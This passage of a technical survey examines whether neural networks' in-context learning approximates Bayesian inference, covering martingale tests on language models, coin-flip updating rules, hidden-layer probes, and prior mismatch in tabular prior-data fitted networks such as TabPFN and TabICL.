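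Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. Suppose that half of the training tasks put weight only on features a and b, and the other half only on a and c. A task that uses b and c together never appears, and the exact Bayesian predictor gives it no probability. Kwon and colleagues show that the trained layer still handles this task, along with every other task in the span of the training tasks (any weighted sum of them). The layer fails on tasks outside the span, such as one that uses a fourth feature, and the error depends on the angle between the new task and the span.

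The layer generalises because it is too simple to represent its training prior. It multiplies a summary of the examples by a fixed matrix, and the best matrix depends only on the average products of pairs of weights. Two separate planes of tasks and a single Gaussian cloud with the same averages have the same best matrix, so a layer trained on the planes learns the predictor for the cloud.

The span can't fully explain how larger transformers generalise, though. Even a 15° cap spans the entire space, yet the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed outside them. A more flexible network can learn a narrow prior more faithfully, and so take on more of that prior's limits.

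### Priors with heavier tails

Another way to cover unusual tasks is to make extreme ones more common in training. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. The probability of extreme tasks falls off much more slowly under a heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t-distribution, than under a Gaussian prior.

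The gain comes from the term log(1/w(θ)) in the exact predictor's extra loss, where w is the prior density. For a task with parameter 6, this term is about 27 bits under a standard Gaussian prior and about 9 bits under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The exact predictor therefore needs much less data to identify this unusual task under the t-distribution.

A heavy-tailed prior makes training harder because a finite sample of tasks represents it poorly. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the network's training loss and its expected loss on new tasks from the same prior. In the favourable case, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks. For this bound to hold with probability 1 − δ, the average of the task's size raised to a power of at least log(N/δ) must be finite under the prior. With 100,000 tasks and δ = 0.01, the smallest whole-number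 power that qualifies is 17. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, even the average of the third power is infinite.

Their experiments on randomly fluctuating processes, some with long memory, agreed with both predictions. Heavier tails are therefore most useful when training data are plentiful, as they usually are for synthetic tasks.

### Tasks far from the training distribution

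Most of these successes involve linear functions, where one short rule works for every task. Results are worse when the new tasks involve a different kind of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained a transformer on some types of function and tested it on others. The transformer behaved as though it were choosing the best-fitting function from the types it was trained on, much as an exact Bayesian would.

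Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report the broadest failure in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, which compares four architectures, including LSTMs and transformers. Unlike the other studies in this section, they used gradient-based meta-learning. This method learns good starting weights and step sizes, and the network then adapts to each new task by changing its weights, here in a single step. Their results therefore don't apply directly to networks that adapt with fixed weights.

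In one of their problems, each task was to learn the remainder when dividing a whole number below 100 by a particular divisor. Networks trained on odd divisors up to 39 had mean squared errors of about 0.8 to 2.5 on even divisors up to 40. Networks trained on divisors from 1 to 20 had errors of 52 to 113 on divisors from 21 to 40. Always predicting the average remainder would give an error of roughly 80. Both versions used 20 training divisors, so the difference came from where the new divisors lay relative to the training ones rather than from the number of training tasks.

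Here, even when given all 100 numbers with their noisy remainders, every architecture did worse from its meta-learned starting weights than from random ones. The LSTM that took numbers as strings of bits had the lowest error on familiar divisors (0.018) and the highest on unfamiliar ones (113). Bencomo and colleagues plotted an LSTM's predictions and found that it fitted curves resembling those of the training divisors, despite clear evidence against them. An exact Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only divisors up to 20 would also fail, so approximating it better would not have helped.

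### When a departure from exact Bayes helps

Departing from the exact predictor helps if the network's substitute rule predicts the new tasks better. Ridge regression does so on new Gaussian weight vectors because it is the exact predictor for them. On the rare tasks discussed earlier, the exact predictor already does well, so a departure can improve predictions only slightly and may make them much worse. The result also depends on the mix of tasks in use and on how long each task lasts.

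For example, suppose the exact predictor is the earlier one that allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, but the network follows Laplace's rule. On the 0.6 coin, the network's total loss is about 1 bit higher than the exact predictor's over 10 typical flips, and 3.7 bits higher over 1,000. On the 0.9 coin, it is about 2 bits lower over 10 flips and 322 bits lower over 1,000. If the network meets only these two coins, Laplace's rule gives a lower average loss over 10 flips when the 0.9 coin makes up more than about a third of cases. Over 1,000 flips, just over 1% is enough. The training loss doesn't measure this benefit because it is computed only on coins with the listed biases, where departing from the exact predictor only increases the loss.

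## Whether a network's predictions express consistent Bayesian beliefs

A network that matches Bayesian predictions in training may make predictions that are all consistent with updating a single prior by Bayes' rule. If so, we can predict its behaviour on new data by calculating what an exact Bayesian with that prior would do, just as LIN's regret matched that of the networks trained on its data. But the network may instead have learned a procedure that gives the right outputs only on familiar sequences, in which case the prior is a poor guide to its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of network have low training loss, so distinguishing them requires evidence about how their predictions relate to each other or what they store internally.

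### The martingale test

Suppose a Bayesian model predicts the flips of a coin, then samples more flips from its own predictions and updates on them as if they were real. Its later predictions will equal its current one on average, because the sampled flips contain no information about the real coin. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Laplace's rule shows how this works. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Now sample the next flip from that prediction. Two times in three the sample is heads and the prediction rises to 3/4, and otherwise it falls to 1/2. The average is

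2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

which is where it started. The same holds for continuations of any length. Suppose another predictor overreacts and gives heads a probability of 0.9 after two heads, but otherwise agrees with Laplace's rule. Its average after one sampled flip is 0.77, so it becomes more confident of heads because of a flip it made up. No prior over coins with a fixed bias can produce this.

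To test a network, researchers give it some real data, let it generate many continuations and check whether its average prediction drifts. They don't need to know the training prior, so they can use the test on large language models.

Passing the martingale test is fairly weak evidence, though. For example, suppose a predictor moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail. If it predicts heads with probability p and the next flip is sampled from that prediction, its average next prediction is 0.9p + 0.1p = p, so it passes at every step. But it gives recent flips more weight. Starting from 0.5, it predicts 0.495 after a head and then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail and then a head. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed bias would ignore the order. Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, a predictor that gives every reordering of a sequence the same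 probability, at every length, is the exact Bayesian predictor for some prior over biases. Indifference to order is therefore a stronger condition than the martingale property, which it implies.

### Language models and the cost of inconsistency

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. All are now several generations old. In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and then generated 25 or 100 more. They compared the drift with the range expected from an exact Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. A Beta(1, 11) prior gave almost the same range, so the choice of prior hardly mattered.

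Most models stayed within the range over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly within the next 50 numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. In a separate check, the uncertainty implied by Llama-2-7B's and GPT-3.5's continuations shrank more slowly with extra data than Bayesian inference requires.

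Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They are right that it isn't exact Bayesian inference, but long continuations are a harsh test of any approximation. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of switching to some other kind of text, 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip ones will include a switch. The researchers made this argument themselves and removed outliers because of it. Their test also doesn't measure how much worse the inconsistency makes the predictions.

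Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose using log loss to measure how much order sensitivity worsens predictions. They prove that a model's extra loss relative to the exact prediction, averaged over orders, equals the extra loss of its averaged prediction plus a nonnegative term due to order sensitivity. For example, suppose the exact prediction after a certain set of flips is 0.7, but a model predicts 0.6 for half the orders of those flips and 0.8 for the other half. Its average extra loss is about 0.036 bits, all of it due to order sensitivity because the averaged prediction is exactly right.

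After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of exact Bayesian predictions, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. The researchers first mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into their predictions to prevent infinite losses. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, particularly after few examples.

These losses are small, but they apply to a single flip. By flip 256, the exact predictor itself loses only about 0.003 bits per flip from not knowing the bias. The small networks trained on coins with hidden switches lost about 0.014 bits more than PTW over a whole sequence, roughly what these language models lose on one flip. The measurement is also an average, so it barely reflects performance on data that ordinary coins rarely produce.

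### How newer models update on coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tracks the predictions of open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, flip by flip and looks for the updating rule that fits them best. When asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, without being shown any earlier flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model the coin's bias had little effect unless it had been trained to follow instructions, and models without that training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Showing the models actual flips worked much better. Three flips clearly improved their predictions, although even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias.

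The researchers then showed the models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes a fixed bias, fitted the predictions poorly. A version with forgetting fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. With every new flip, this version multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a discount factor γ. Ordinary updating has γ = 1. If γ is below 1, the total weight of all flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which the table lists as the effective memory.

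| Model | Best-fitting discount factor | Effective memory in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors. The discount seems too large to call slight. On a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, even with a discount factor of 0.91, the prediction keeps fluctuating by about 0.09 in either direction, however long the sequence. An exact Bayesian's estimate would typically be off by about 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.01 after 1,000.

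Forgetting can be Bayesian, since a prior under which coins can change also discounts old flips. But a Bayesian with such a prior would rely on a long history while the flips looked stable and on a short one after an apparent switch. A single discount factor can't reproduce this. The martingale test wouldn't show whether the forgetting is Bayesian, because the discounting rule passes it for every γ.

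*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by showing them 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and comparing their predictions with Laplace's rule. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often overshot, predicting close to 0 or 1 for coins with biases of 0.25 and 0.75. The smaller models' predictions could also change visibly when the same flips arrived in a single message.

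A second experiment tests more directly whether a posterior drives the predictions. The models saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then estimated the user's type and predicted the rating of another film. A Bayesian's answers to these two questions are linked, because the predicted rating is an average over the types, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably predict the rating better. Part of the gap between the models and the exact Bayesian predictor is unavoidable, since the models received only each type's average rating per film while the exact predictor used the full distributions. But that doesn't explain why better estimates of the type didn't reliably improve the predicted ratings. A model's stated posterior may therefore be of little use in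 anticipating its predictions.

### Inconsistency that fades

Some inconsistency disappears after a few steps. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over the first five or so answers and then settled. The drift largely vanished when the researchers first inserted five answers sampled separately from the model. Fine-tuning the model to be consistent also reduced the drift, without lowering accuracy.

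Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to the warm-up period of a sampling algorithm. They acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The comparison also has a practical weakness, because people normally use a model's first answer, which may rest on different probabilities from the ones the model later settles on.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to step-by-step reasoning by measuring whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which reasoning will change it. If a model that leans towards "yes" tends to become more convinced of "yes", its updates are predictable in a way that a Bayesian's would not be.

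Prior-data fitted networks show a similar early drift. In an initial exploration, Müller and colleagues found that the average standard deviation of the networks' predictions shrank slightly over the first few self-generated data points and then stabilised. Aswadi and colleagues review studies in which TabPFN, a widely used network of this type, also fails the martingale test. In one of the studies they cite, uncertainty intervals built from TabPFN's own continuations still contained the true value about as often as they should, so a network's uncertainty estimates can still be useful even if it fails the test.

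### Reading beliefs from simulated continuations

A network's continuations can also reveal its implied beliefs. Suppose one predictor assigns all its probability to a coin being fair, while another assigns half to the coin having two heads and half to it having two tails. Both give the first flip a 50% chance of heads. If each then generates a sequence by sampling one flip at a time, conditioning on the flips so far, the first produces a mix of heads and tails and the second produces only heads or only tails. The proportion of heads in a long continuation is a draw from the predictor's prior over the coin's bias if the continuation starts with no data, or from its posterior if the continuation starts after some observed flips.

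Before using this method to study lists of training tasks, Aswadi and colleagues checked it on a small transformer trained on coins with uniformly random biases. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. With no data, the proportions of heads closely followed the uniform training prior. After 5 heads and 27 tails, they closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). This agreement is stronger evidence of consistent Bayesian beliefs than matching predictions alone.

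They then trained networks on short lists of tasks and tested them on data from tasks that weren't on the list. One network was trained on eight urns containing balls of twelve colours. Given draws from a new urn, its implied posterior was close to the exact posterior for those eight urns, so it responded much as an exact Bayesian with the wrong prior would. A network trained on four Markov chains gave a similar result, though the match was less clear. In both cases, the network's response to data that didn't fit its training prior could be predicted from that prior. The exception was the regression network described earlier, whose implied posterior matched neither exact posterior.

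One possible reason is that the method isn't valid for that network, because it assumes that the order of the data eventually stops mattering. The method can give a misleading result for the predictor that moves by a tenth after each flip. That predictor's steps shrink to nothing only as its prediction approaches 0 or 1, so each of its continuations eventually becomes all heads or all tails. Taken literally, these continuations would imply a belief that every coin always lands the same way, yet on real flips of a fair coin the predictions stay around 0.5. Aswadi and colleagues know of no practical way to check the assumption on a trained network, and attempts on TabPFN were inconclusive because they needed too many samples.

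### What the hidden layers contain

A network might also store a posterior in its hidden layers. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) looked for one in networks trained on three problems from neuroscience with known Bayesian solutions. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond noisily to the same stimulus, and the network has to estimate the stimulus by giving the more reliable group more weight. In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different stimulus, and the network estimates the sum of the two stimuli. In Kalman filtering, a recurrent network has to track a hidden, changing quantity from noisy measurements.

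The researchers varied the strength of the neurons' responses, or the measurement noise, between trials. To test extrapolation, they trained the networks on values of 0.25 and 0.5 and tested them on 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Accuracy fell only mildly on all three problems and stayed close to the Bayesian optimum.

To examine the hidden layers, they trained separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct either the exact posterior or the original inputs from the hidden activity. If a layer represents the posterior, probes should be able to recover the posterior from it but not the other details of the inputs. Both tests are needed because a layer that merely copies its inputs also contains everything needed to compute the posterior.

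None of the networks encoded the posterior while discarding the rest of the input. In the first two problems, probes recovered the posterior fairly well from the networks, but they recovered the inputs about as well as they did from a layer that copies its inputs. The recurrent networks discarded more of their inputs, especially older ones, but the posterior was harder to recover from them than from a copying layer with a similar memory limit. Shrinking the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 didn't help. Kalburge and Lengyel also tried a weaker criterion, which lets a layer keep extra information as long as a simple linear readout gives the posterior. The networks didn't consistently meet this criterion.

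A network can therefore extrapolate with only mild loss even if it has no clean internal posterior. But its estimates can be accurate even when it has lost information about uncertainty. By the end of extrapolation training on cue combination, the hidden layer contained about as much information as a perfect estimate of the posterior mean with a fixed error bar. That network would give good estimates but a poor indication of which ones are unreliable.

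Requiring a network to discard surplus information is a strict test, since the LSTMs that Mikulik and colleagues tested also kept more information than the exact predictor needs and still matched its predictions. The loss function also matters, because Kalburge and Lengyel trained with squared error, which rewards only a good estimate of the mean, whereas log loss also penalises a wrong spread. In the coin networks of Genewein and colleagues, which were trained on log loss, the main directions of activity did follow the two quantities that determine the posterior. Nobody has yet applied the strict test to transformers trained on log loss, so Kalburge and Lengyel's result doesn't show that those networks lack a posterior.

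### Mechanisms instead of priors

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, dispute that meta-training installs the intended prior. They are responding to McCoy and Griffiths, who meta-trained LSTMs on simple formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) and concluded that the networks acquired a Bayesian preference for simple rules. Both groups used gradient-based meta-learning, so the networks learned each new language by updating their weights.

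If the networks acquire the training prior, changing that prior should change what they learn. Goodale and colleagues built 5,000 languages of varying complexity and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. Both groups learned new languages equally well, and far better than LSTMs without meta-training.

The researchers also meta-trained LSTMs on one language at a time, such as the language of strings like aabbcc, with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. LSTMs trained on a language of this kind, which requires memory such as a counter, later learned other languages at least as well as those trained on all 5,000. Training on a language that needs no such memory helped little. An exact Bayesian learner whose prior contained only one language could never learn another. The researchers concluded that meta-training had given the LSTMs a reusable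 mechanism, probably a counter. GRUs, a type of recurrent network that can't learn to count in the same way, gained nothing from the same training, which supports this conclusion.

The evidence for a counter is indirect, since the researchers didn't inspect the hidden layers. The single language was also less narrow than it sounds, because they reassigned the symbols at random for each task. With seven symbols available, the equal-numbers language had 210 versions. Still, none of those versions resembles most of the languages that the LSTMs later learned.

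The objection applies only partly to networks that adapt in context. When a network's weights are updated on each new task, the starting weights only need to be a good place to begin learning, and they need not encode how common each task was during training. Networks that adapt in context keep their weights fixed, so the training prior determines the best predictions, whatever mechanism produces them. The experiments in *SelectPFN* confirmed that changing the prior changes what a network detects.

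But the loss has little influence on a fixed-weight network's predictions for data that are rare or absent in training. Those predictions depend on the mechanism the network learned, which is why transformers and LSTMs that both came close to CTW at the trained length behaved so differently on longer sequences.

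## Networks trained on synthetic tables and used on real data

Prior-data fitted networks for tables are the main practical case of prior mismatch. Developers train most of them on computer-generated tables, and people then use them on data from hospitals, banks and laboratories, for example to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Nobody can write down the test prior for this data, so separating the error due to a wrong prior from the network's own error is much harder than it was for coins.

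### How programs invent tables

Most of these programs use a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of some of the others plus random noise. *FTFM* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. The program draws a random causal graph and a random function for each variable, then passes noise through the graph to produce the rows. Some variables become feature columns, one becomes the label, and the rest stay hidden. For classification, the program divides the label's values into classes. The label can cause some features, as a disease causes symptoms, or be caused by others.

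The synthetic tables differ between networks. The original TabPFN drew half of its tables from causal models and half from random neural networks. Later versions added missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). TabICL, an open-source rival, builds 70% of its causal models from small neural networks and 30% from decision trees. For *Mitra* (2025), Zhang, Maddix and colleagues chose a mixture of generators partly by how well the resulting networks did on real tables, so real data can shape a prior even if the network never trains on it. Some developers do train on real tables, and *TabDPT* found that these contain useful signal that synthetic training doesn't easily capture.

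### Accuracy on real tables

The leading networks now predict ordinary tables better than the decision-tree methods that were standard for decades. The usual test is TabArena, which covers 51 real datasets with 748 to 150,000 rows. It ranks methods by Elo rating, where the difference between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its new network ranked first, 84 points ahead of Google's TabFM, which implies a win rate of about 62%. The network also finished 130 points ahead of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional models, and took a fifth of the time. By November, NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular led the ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), with 1,957 points to TabPFN-3.5's 1,859, although their uncertainty ranges overlap.

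Results are more mixed when the rows to predict differ systematically from the rows with known labels. Another benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such cases, with predictions for a new hospital or country and for later dates. Earlier networks trained on synthetic tables did worse than well-tuned conventional models on this kind of data. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted the synthetic prior towards grouped data, wide tables and columns with many categories. The network ranks first on BeyondArena overall. Tuned conventional neural networks still do best on the benchmark's grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-ordered datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, so the new prior may account for only part of the improvement.

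Rankings like these measure total error relative to other methods, so a developer can't learn from them whether a better prior or a better approximation would reduce that error.

### Five sources of error

Hülskamp and colleagues compare a network with an oracle that knows the true task behind every table. Let λ be the share of tasks in use that the training prior can produce, though perhaps with the wrong frequencies. The network's average extra log loss is then

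coverage + λ(amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support.

| Term | Meaning | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Loss from replacing each true task with the closest one that the prior allows | No |
| Amortisation | The network's distance from the exact Bayesian predictor, averaged over the training prior | No |
| Context | The exact predictor's loss from having to infer the task from limited data, averaged over the training prior | No |
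| Transport | The change in the network's average extra loss when some of the prior's tasks become more common and others rarer | Yes |
| Off-support | The network's loss on tasks that the prior can't produce, relative to the closest allowed task | Yes |

The training loss controls only the amortisation error. Transport and off-support error depend on both the network and the tasks it is later used on, which the developers don't know during training. The coverage and context errors don't depend on the network.

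The two-bias coin prior shows why it matters that some terms can be negative. Suppose half the coins in use have a bias of 0.6 and half have a bias of 0.9, while the training prior again allows only 0.4 and 0.6. The predictor sees ten flips and predicts the eleventh. The table gives each term's contribution in bits, already multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, which are both one half.

| Contribution | Exact Bayesian predictor | Network that follows Laplace's rule |
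|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Amortisation | 0 | 0.02 |
| Context | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 0 | 0 |
| Off-support | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Total | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The network does much better in use because its generalisation to the 0.9 coins cancels most of the coverage error. Transport is zero here only because 0.4 and 0.6 coins are equally hard to predict. If a network with a uniform training prior were used only on coins with biases close to 0.9, transport would be about −0.007 bits, because slightly less remains to be learned after ten flips of such a coin than after ten flips of an average one. An exact predictor would also have this term.

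The formula can mislead when the training prior is continuous. A uniform prior, for example, gives a bias of exactly 0.9 a probability of zero, so λ is 0 for a coin with that bias and the network's whole loss counts as off-support error, even though the prior's support includes the coin. The five terms therefore suit a large, varied population of tables better than a single table. Hülskamp and colleagues measure the amortisation error but leave open how to measure the three terms that depend on how well the prior fits real data (coverage, transport and off-support).

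### How closely a network follows its prior

Even the amortisation error cannot be measured for the priors that commercial networks use, because computing the exact answer would require averaging over hidden variables and over graphs of different sizes, and because cutting values into categories makes the probabilities jump abruptly. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore used the simplified prior described earlier, in which a small random neural network supplies the labels. For each task they ran 24 separate sampling chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Adding chains beyond about 12 did not improve the reference answer.

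The network's loss stayed close to the reference from 4 labelled rows to 4,096. With 1,024 or more labelled rows, over 80% of the total KL divergence came from a tenth of the inputs, which lay near the boundary between the two classes. The worst tenth of the tasks accounted for at most a third of the divergence. The network's probabilities were well calibrated on average despite this divergence, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a network is close to the exact posterior predictive distribution.

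The sampling chains also disagree most near the boundary, so the reference is less certain there. But this uncertainty is too small to explain all of the network's error. With 4,096 labelled rows, the network's KL divergence from the pooled reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, and its prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of the inputs.

In another experiment, which isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied normally distributed features by 1.5, 2 or 3 at test time and left the rule for the labels unchanged. An exact Bayesian predictor needs no new prior for this, because the labelling rule doesn't depend on where the features fall. Yet the network's gap from the sampling reference grew with the scale at every size from 64 labelled rows upwards. As with the large matrices that Rabinowitz's LSTM underestimated, the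 extra error came entirely from the network. This is direct evidence, in a controlled setting, that small average errors can grow on rare data, as the amplification theorems allow.

### Disagreement between networks

When developers can't compute the exact posterior predictive distribution, they can still detect some errors by training several networks in the same way, but with different random starting weights and different synthetic tables. The networks are all trained to approximate this distribution, so if their predictions disagree, at least one is wrong.

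Hülskamp and colleagues did this with small versions of TabICLv2, TabICL's successor, and of nanoTabPFN, a simplified TabPFN. As the number of training tables M grew, the estimation error, which is the part of the amortisation error that comes from training on finitely many tables, fell roughly as 1/M, by a factor of 30 to 50 in all. Disagreement between separately trained networks on real tables fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Beyond about 10,000 training tables, the share of rows on which two TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. For nanoTabPFN it fell from 6.7% to 3.7%. Enlarging TabICLv2 from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

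Averaging the networks' predictions removes the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their log losses are 0.15 and 1 bit, which average 0.58, but the loss of their averaged prediction, 0.7, is only 0.51. For any set of networks and any true task, inside or outside the prior's support, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average loss. Averaging can't correct an error that all the networks share, and such an error doesn't show up as disagreement between them. For example, if ten networks all assign a sticky coin a probability of 0.5, their average is also 0.5 and they don't disagree.

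On 30 real classification datasets with 1,000 labelled rows, ensembles of four or eight small TabICLv2 networks improved the log predictive density (the average log probability of the true label) by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. The gains were similar with 10,000 rows, more than the networks were trained on. For full-size networks, with 27.5 million parameters, the gain on 170 datasets was 0.8% after each of three training stages. Four networks gave about 85% of the benefit of eight. The full-size ensemble roughly matched the official TabICLv2 on TabArena, although each member had trained for only about a quarter as many steps. Training the members in parallel cuts the elapsed training time to about 37% of the official network's, but the ensemble takes about three times as much computation to train and eight times as much for each prediction.

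Networks should also disagree more on unfamiliar data, where the training loss does little to make their predictions agree. Full-size networks chose different classes at a median rate across datasets of 1.0% on TabArena tables within the trained size limits and 2.2% on BeyondArena tables that fell outside those limits or had grouped or time-ordered rows. A more sensitive measure, which compares whole predicted distributions, rose about fourfold. Most of the BeyondArena tables had more rows, columns or classes than any in training, so the increase may come more from the size of the tables than from unfamiliar relationships within them.

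### When features change the inferred task

A network can also draw an unhelpful conclusion from the features even when it follows its prior. In many synthetic priors, the features in a table carry information about how the label depends on them. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, call a prior separable if it draws the feature distribution and the labeling rule independently. Under any other prior, an exact Bayesian predictor treats the features of the row it is predicting as evidence about the labeling rule.

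For example, suppose a prior contains two equally common kinds of hospital. In the first, 20% of patients are old and 30% have a certain disease. In the second, 80% are old and 70% have the disease. Within each hospital, old and young patients are equally likely to have it. Given one old patient and no other data, the exact predictor assigns the second kind of hospital four times the probability of the first, so the predicted risk is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. For a young patient, the predicted risk is 38%. Age affects the prediction only because it helps identify the kind of hospital.

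If the prior is right, this is good inference, and its effect on typical patients fades as records from the hospital accumulate. But suppose the real hospital has 80% old patients and a disease rate of 30%. The prior contains the correct rate, though never together with so many old patients. As described earlier, the posterior normally settles on the task with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and for whole rows this divergence is the sum

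KL for the features + KL for the labels given the features.

The first hospital diverges from the real data by 1.2 bits per patient, all from age, and the second by 0.49 bits, all from disease rate, so the posterior favours the second. After ten typical patients, eight of them old and three ill, the odds in its favour are already 138 to 1. The predictor then puts every patient's risk close to 70%, and more records strengthen the error. Under a separable prior with the same ages and disease rates, all four combinations would be possible and the posterior would settle on the correct one.

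Kobialka and colleagues prove that when the posterior settles in this way, a separable prior always leads to the best label rule in its support, while the loss under other priors can be arbitrarily large. In the five-term formula, coverage compares only the labels given the features, so it is zero in the hospital example, and the exact predictor's failure counts as off-support error. A prior can therefore contain every label rule that matters and still lead to bad predictions because it ties those rules to the wrong features.

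Common priors are unlikely to be separable. A random causal model produces the features and the label from the same graph, which links them even in simple linear cases. Mixing generators adds another link when the generators differ in both their features and their label rules, because the features then indicate which generator made the table, and therefore something about the labels. TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra all use mixtures of this kind. To test whether networks learn to use this information, Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL on a small prior for which the exact answer is known. Its predictions followed those of the predictor that learns from the query's features.

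This complicates some earlier tests. If researchers compare such a network with a reference that ignores the query's features, they will mistake correct inference for network error. In one example, this mistake exaggerated the network's error about 95-fold. Hülskamp and colleagues' sampling reference avoids the problem because they drew the labelling network independently of the features.

The martingale test can also fail for an exact predictor. In the hospital example, an exact predictor gives an old patient a 62% risk. If an invented old patient is added, with a diagnosis drawn from that prediction, the predicted risk rises to 67% on average, because the added patient's age is further evidence for the second hospital. TabPFN's failures on this test therefore don't prove that it departs from its own posterior.

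The link between features and labels can also be useful. Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL that accepts extra unlabeled rows, and it was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than a matching network without those rows. They don't know whether non-separable priors help or hurt the leading networks overall. Finding out would require fully retraining one of those networks on a separable version of its prior.

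### Synthetic tables compared with real ones

The tables these programs generate look little like real ones. *Mind the Gap?* (Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri, 2026) compared TabICL's synthetic tables with a large collection from the web and 384 tables from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It summarised each table by 70 numbers describing its columns and the correlations between them. A real table counted as covered if it was about as close to its nearest synthetic tables as synthetic tables usually are to each other. By this measure, the synthetic tables covered about 9% of the web tables and 16% of the Kaggle tables, whereas the real collections covered about 98% of the synthetic tables. A simple classifier could tell synthetic tables from real ones almost perfectly.

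Davies and colleagues tried more than 86,000 combinations of the generator's settings, and the classifier still easily separated synthetic tables from real ones under every combination. The problem therefore seems to lie in how the generator works. They could study only TabICL's prior, because the makers of TabPFN and Mitra have not released enough detail about theirs.

Davies and colleagues tested whether TabICL does worse on real tables that are less like its synthetic training data. Across 200 benchmark datasets, they found no significant correlation between a table's distance from the synthetic prior and TabICL's performance relative to conventional methods. They got the same result when they measured distance in TabICL's internal representations. The test had a good chance of detecting any correlation stronger than 0.2, but there could be a weaker one. Because they measured performance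 relative to conventional methods, they could also have missed a loss that affected TabICL and those methods equally.

The definition of coverage error suggests a reason for this result. A real table has zero coverage error if its labels follow a rule that the prior contains, even if its columns are unlike any in training. Davies and colleagues mostly measured the shapes of columns and the correlations between them, which are weak evidence of whether the prior contains the right rule. Unusual columns can still increase the network's own error, as the rescaling experiment showed, but the increase may be small for the tables in these benchmarks.

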